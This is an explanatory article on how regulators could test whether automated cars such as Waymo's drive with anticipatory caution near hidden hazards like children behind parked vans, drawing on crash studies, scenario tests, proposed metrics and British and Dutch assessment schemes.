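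If Waymo's cars often braked without good reason, we would expect other drivers to rear-end them unusually often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint published by the IIHS, compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. The data cover 2021 to 2024 and exclude motorways. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

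| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate relative to humans' (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |

Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, compared with about 22 expected at the rate for human-driven cars. The 40 per cent reduction is uncertain because the confidence interval just includes no difference, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that automated cars are much more likely to be hit from behind.

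The same figures help explain why that claim sounds plausible. Being hit from behind accounted for 20 per cent of Waymo's crashes but only 11 per cent of human drivers'. It appears to have happened to Waymo's cars less often per mile, but they had so few other crashes that it made up a larger share. Anyone who reads a list of Waymo's crashes without counting the miles could easily conclude that its cars brake too much.

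The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported also involves judgement. Teoh and colleagues did not separate crashes after sudden braking from those in which a driver ran into a car that had been waiting at a red light. Still, the data come from before Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025, so that change did not cause the lower rate.

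The study is too small to test whether Waymo's cars confuse pedestrians or cyclists. It includes only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

### Overtaking a slow or stopped car

Impatient drivers may also try to get past a cautious car. This can be dangerous if the car has stopped for a pedestrian, because the car may hide the pedestrian from the overtaking driver until the last moment. The study's rear-end figures don't show how often this happens, since a driver who swerves round a stopped Waymo may hit someone else instead.

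Drivers are probably more tempted to overtake when a delay is long and they can't see a reason for it. A car that slows to 20 km/h past a row of parked cars outside a school delays the driver behind by seconds, and the reason is fairly obvious. A car that freezes in the middle of the street may block it for minutes with no visible reason. Overtaking is therefore a stronger argument against hesitation than against a low approach speed.

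This defence of driving slowly has limits. If a car drove at 20 km/h for several kilometres on a clear main road, the delay would be much longer and the reason less obvious. A developer can keep the delay short by reserving the lowest speeds for places where someone may step out. If a queue still forms behind an empty robotaxi, the car can pull over where there is room and let the drivers behind it pass.

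## How can anticipatory caution be tested?

Driving carelessly past a school usually doesn't cause a crash, because nobody steps into the road. To test anticipatory caution, regulators therefore have to measure how a car drives when no hazard appears, which crash statistics and most track tests don't do.

### What crash counts miss

Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to the Department for Transport. Waymo later put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91 per cent. The department also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which used data from Waymo and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

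Independent work supports the cyclist figure less well. An 82 per cent reduction would put Waymo's rate at 0.18 times the human rate, which is below the confidence interval for cyclist crashes in the IIHS preprint. The studies may still be compatible, because Waymo counted crashes with injuries, while the IIHS counted crashes that someone would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's estimate also has a margin of error.

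The human benchmark is uncertain too. The Department for Transport warns that British statistics may not cover the full range of collisions and that recording problems in some police forces make local comparisons unreliable. If police records miss minor crashes by human drivers and a company reports every crash involving its vehicles, the company's fleet will look worse than it is.

Serious crashes are also too rare to test caution quickly. In the IIHS preprint, Waymo's cars hit a pedestrian about once in 50 million miles. If careful drivers had the same rate, a fleet that halved it would need to drive more than a billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. By then, the company would have changed the software many times.

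Even with enough miles of data, fast reactions can hide a careless approach. The table assumes that children run into the path of passing cars at random moments, without looking. It also assumes that people respond in 1 second and machines in 0.2 seconds, and that both brake at 7 m/s². The injury column uses a curve drawn through Monfort and Mueller's estimates for people aged 16 and over. In both columns, the ordinary driver's value is 100.

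| Driving past the school | Children hit | Children seriously injured or killed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver at 50 km/h | 100 | 100 |
| Machine at 50 km/h | 60 | 45 |
| Careful driver at 30 km/h | 80 | 27 |
| Machine at 30 km/h | 40 | 11 |

If a company's cars passed at 50 km/h, they would seriously injure about two thirds more children than careful drivers would, and four times as many as the same cars would at 30 km/h. The company could still truthfully report fewer collisions than careful drivers have and less than half the serious injuries of ordinary traffic.

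Waymo's reported reductions in crashes are larger than quick reactions alone produce in this example, so its cars may also approach more slowly than people do. But the difference could also arise because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, or because many pedestrian crashes don't involve anyone hidden from view. Crash totals alone can't show how much each of these contributes.

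### Tests that set the speed beforehand

Scenario tests stage hazards, so testers don't have to wait for real crashes. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has a test in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. If the tester sets the approach speed in such a test, the result depends only on how the car reacts.

Suppose a dummy appears 12 metres ahead of each of two cars that brake at 7 m/s². Car A responds in 0.2 seconds but would pass a school at 50 km/h if it controlled its own speed. Car B responds in 0.5 seconds but would slow to 30 km/h.

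| | Tester sets 40 km/h | Car chooses its own speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | stops 1 m short | hits the dummy at 29 km/h |
| Car B | hits the dummy at 21 km/h | stops 3 m short |

The fixed-speed test passes the car that is more dangerous on a school street. The tester could measure caution as well as reactions by starting the run 200 metres back and letting the software set the speed. The track would then need to look enough like a school street for the software to recognise the danger.

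Waymo's collision-avoidance testing covers a much wider range of conflicts. According to Kusano and colleagues, each scenario requires an urgent response to another road user's surprising action. Waymo draws the scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, its own test driving and expert knowledge. It relies heavily on simulation, using sensor data recorded on a test track or generated by a model, and validates the results with track tests.

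Waymo then groups the scenarios by type of conflict and road user, and requires its software to at least roughly match NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, in each group. Good results with other cars therefore can't make up for bad ones with pedestrians. NIEON is a demanding comparison. When Waymo put it in place of the responding driver in reconstructed fatal collisions, it prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk. But Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results can't be used to predict a crash rate.

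These tests can measure anticipation only if the scenario starts early enough for the software to choose a speed. If a simulation begins one second before the child emerges, with the car already at 40 km/h, software that would have slowed to 25 km/h gets no credit for it. Kusano and colleagues describe the programme as one of several that Waymo uses to decide whether its software is ready, so even if this programme tests caution poorly, Waymo may test it in another.

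### Measuring the approach

The simplest measures of caution are the car's speed and its distance from the parked vehicles as it reaches the edge of something that blocks its view, such as the front corner of a van. It is also useful to record where the car begins to slow, because a car that brakes hard just before the van has anticipated less than one that began slowing 50 metres earlier.

Speed and distance can be combined by asking whether the car could have stopped if someone had emerged. The tester takes a recording of an uneventful pass, adds a hypothetical child at each moment, and calculates for how long the car would have been unable to avoid the child. For a car at a steady speed, that period is

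exposed time = t + v/(2a) − g/w

Here g is the distance from the hiding place to the car's path, and w is the child's speed. The first two terms are the period, described earlier, in which the car can no longer stop, and g/w is the time the child takes to reach the car's path. If the result is negative, the exposed time is zero.

If an automated vehicle travelling at 40 km/h has a response time of 0.2 seconds, and a child runs out at 10 km/h from a hiding place 1 metre from its path, the exposed time is 0.63 seconds. Slowing to 30 km/h cuts this to 0.44 seconds, and also passing 1 metre further from the hiding place cuts it to less than 0.1 seconds.

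The tester can use each car's own response time, which shows how much danger the child was in, or a standard 1 second for every car, which shows only how carefully the car approached. With the standard time, a person and a machine that drove identically would get the same score. Publishing both results would be sensible, because people disagree about whether a machine should match a careful driver's speed or safety margin. Fixed-speed tests are still useful because they can measure each car's own response time and braking.

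Some common measures of good driving would reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a car that held 50 km/h past the school would get a perfect score on a test that limits harsh acceleration and braking, because it never braked. *Assessing driving behaviour using acceleration thresholds* (Stefan, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft, notes that no guidelines exist for how driving-test organisations should use sensor data.

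### A paired trial on one street

To test whether a car responds to cues, a tester can send it down the same street with and without them. Harré made this kind of comparison for human drivers in Auckland. For an automated car, the tester could use a street with a 50 km/h limit and a row of parked vans, with nobody stepping into the road on any pass. The pavement would be empty on some passes, and on others children would be playing behind a fence or a school bus would be parked nearby.

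The fence keeps the visible children from reaching the road, so the car has a reason to slow only if it treats them as a sign that others may be hidden behind the vans. Without the fence, the car might slow simply because it had detected a child at the kerb. In Texas, the bus's signals should be off, because stopping for active signals would show only that the car obeyed the law.

The table gives invented results for four cars that respond in 0.2 seconds and pass 2 metres from where a child could be hiding. The last column uses the same running child as before.

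| | Average speed without cues | Average speed with cues | Exposed time with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 40 km/h | 39 km/h | 0.25 s |
| Car B | 40 km/h | 25 km/h | none |
| Car C | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | none |
| Car D | 50 km/h | 38 km/h | 0.23 s |

Car A does not respond to the cues. Car B slows when there is reason to. Car C protects the child but may pass every parked van very slowly. Car D slows by 12 km/h but would leave a child almost as exposed as car A would, so a score based only on the drop in speed would be far too high.

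This trial needs little driving. If a car's speed typically varies by about 4 km/h from pass to pass, about a dozen passes in each condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 km/h drop. Detecting a 3 km/h drop, about as much as the Auckland drivers slowed for children waiting to cross, would take about 30 passes in each. The tester should mix the two conditions in random order and discard any pass on which a vehicle ahead slowed the car.

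Some passes should have the same vans beside a long blank wall with no pavement or doors, to catch software that slows for any van, even where a pedestrian is unlikely to step out. The tester should also repeat the trial on streets without speed humps or school signs, in case the software relies on those. Skilled human drivers who don't know the purpose of the test could drive the same passes, to show how much a careful person slows down.

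A company could run a cheaper version from its existing records by comparing passes at 8.30 on school mornings with passes at the same time during the holidays. The company would have less control over what else changed, such as the number of parked cars, but it could cover hundreds of streets.

### Putting the car through a driving test

Driving examiners already judge how people drive when nothing goes wrong. In Britain, examiners from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) observe candidates directly and mark their driving against a set list of competencies, according to the DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*. The DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted this framework into behavioural competencies for automated vehicles.

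The agencies intend to use these competencies first to help assess companies that want to run pilots in Britain without a safety driver. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), assessors audit the company's processes, examine its safety case, and then run spot checks on the road, on a track and in simulation.

An examiner could mark a car down for passing a school at 40 km/h even if nobody appeared, which wouldn't show up in a crash count. But an examiner who only watches can't tell whether a car slowed because of the school or because of a bend ahead. When the DVSA recruits examiners, it addresses this by having applicants spend about five minutes of a roughly 45-minute drive talking through what they observe, how they rank the risks and what they plan to do (*Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive*, 2025).

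The closest equivalent for an automated car is a record of what it detected and what speed it planned. A written explanation from the driving software would be less reliable, because some research models describe a pedestrian correctly and then plan a path that hits them.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, would compare an automated car with its benchmark, a driver good enough to train as an examiner. According to the Department for Transport, assessors would compare the car's behaviour with human driving standards in several categories. On a school street, they could ask whether such a driver would have slowed or moved out before reaching the vans, and mark the car down if it did neither. For now, RDW is considering the method only for automated lane keeping, which UN Regulation 157 covers on motorways, where there are few pedestrians.

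Assessors would still need to know how this driver behaves. In *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024), Esra van Dam, who works on human factors at the Dutch research institute TNO, asks what "competent and careful" means specifically and how to measure it. A later TNO leaflet (2025) proposes finding the range of competent drivers' values on each measure, then reporting where a human or artificial driver needs to improve. If competent drivers passed the vans at 22 to 32 km/h, a car at 40 would get a poor mark for anticipation. But if TNO included too many ordinary drivers, the range could widen to include 40.

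In the presentation *Towards Autonomous Driving*, RDW adviser Vroegop (2024) adds that automated driving must be recognisable, understandable and predictable. By that standard, a car that slowed gradually for the vans should do better than one that braked sharply or kept hesitating.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues at Imperial College London propose a numerical system for evaluating automated driving in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024). They object that most simulation tests judge driving only by whether the car avoids collisions. A car that parks across two spaces would pass such a test, even though this is not competent driving.

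Their framework is a grid. Each row is a driving skill, such as responding to a member of the public who is directing traffic after a collision. Each column is one of ten characteristics, two of which are anticipation and caution. The cells contain measurements, with pass marks taken from recordings of "optimal driving". The framework combines the results into a score for each skill and an overall score for the car.

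Reddy and colleagues suggest measures of caution such as proportional stopping distance, the distance left before a possible collision point divided by the shortest distance in which the car could stop. If the ratio is below 1, the car can't stop in time. To apply this measure to an uneventful pass, the tester would have to assume a collision point in front of the van. They also suggest post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, which can't be calculated if nobody steps out.

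Combining the scores could hide poor anticipation. A car that scored 2 out of 10 for anticipation and 9 for every other characteristic would average 8.3. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum for each characteristic. The pass marks also depend on who decides which recordings are optimal. Reddy and colleagues have not yet demonstrated the framework and leave tests in simulation to future work.

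Of these approaches, the Imperial grid would give the most detailed score, but the British competencies are closest to practical use. An examiner's judgement would work well alongside a measurement of exposed time, because the examiner can decide whether the scene required caution and the measurement shows how cautious the car was.

### When examiners disagree

Two examiners may agree on most passes but disagree about which ones are careless. Suppose they watch the same 100 passes and each marks ten as careless, but only four of those are the same. They agree on 88 of the 100 passes, but on only four of the 16 that at least one of them called careless.

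The DVSA tries to keep its examiners consistent through training, supervision and quality checks, and the Chief Driving Examiner sets the standard. For automated cars, several examiners could also mark the same recordings separately, without knowing whether anyone later stepped into the road. If they disagreed widely about a street, the regulator would know that "careful" needed a clearer definition there.

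In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a summary of its response to the draft British principles, the trade association techUK prefers assessing behaviour to setting numerical targets and asks regulators to judge classes of behaviour in context. Considering context is reasonable for a single fast pass, which may have a good explanation, but examiners who do so without measurements are more likely to disagree with each other.

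### Gaming the test

Developers who know how a test works can improve the score without making the car more careful. For example, if testers measure speed only at the front corner of the van, the software could brake just before that point and accelerate right after. Testers can prevent this by calculating exposed time along the whole row. If they reward the drop in speed between the two halves of a paired trial, a developer could increase the drop by making the car drive faster when there are no cues.

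A test is easier to game if the route is fixed. Pitane Blue describes a Dutch plan for a vehicle "driving test" that would begin with a simple vehicle on a fixed route of a few kilometres. That is a sensible way to develop the method, but a developer could store a low speed for every awkward corner on the route. The car would then pass even if it couldn't recognise the same danger elsewhere. Examiners could instead choose streets at random on the day and vary the cues.

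A car that passes may also behave differently after its next software update, as Waymo's cars did around school buses in Austin. The British pilot scheme requires companies to notify the Vehicle Certification Agency before certain hardware or software changes. The agency could ask for a new paired trial after any update that affects prediction or planning, since the driving would take only a few hours.

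### The records outsiders would need

Companies in the British pilots will have to report safety-relevant occurrences, such as collisions and traffic infractions. They must send a first notification within 24 hours and some fuller reports within 30 days. Passenger services must also report dangerous occurrences that could reasonably have led to a collision. But a company probably wouldn't have to report that its car passed a school at 40 km/h, within the limit and with nobody in the road. Outsiders would have no record of this careless driving until it led to a collision or a near miss.

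Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, an article about their law firm's response to the consultation, point out that the draft principles don't expressly address data collection. The Department for Transport is developing its monitoring rules separately and has powers under the Automated Vehicles Act to require data, so it could still ask for records of uneventful passes. The most useful would be:

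| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Video from at least 10 seconds before the parked vehicles | Which cues a careful driver could have seen |
| Actual speed and position | The exposed time, and where the car began to slow |
| Planned speed, with the time of each change | Whether the software chose to slow before it detected anyone |
| Detected road users and hidden areas | Whether the software missed the cue or detected it and did nothing |
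| Software version | Whether the result still applies to the current cars |

Video, speed and position would be enough to score how a car approaches a hazard. Its planned speed and the hazards it detected help to explain why it drove that way. For example, if a car passed the vans at 25 km/h only because the vehicle in front was slow, its planned speed might have been 45 km/h.

The regulator should choose which passes to examine, because a company would offer its best. If examiners found no careless approach in 300 passes drawn at random from school streets, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 passes on those streets involved one. Companies would have to keep recordings of ordinary driving long enough for the regulator to draw the sample.

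These recordings would show children on their way to school, so the regulator would need to blur faces and restrict access. Companies may also object to revealing how their software plans. Waymo's answers to NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision are blank in the public copy. A regulator could examine the planned speeds in confidence and publish only the actual speeds, distances and exposed times, which anyone with a roadside camera could check.
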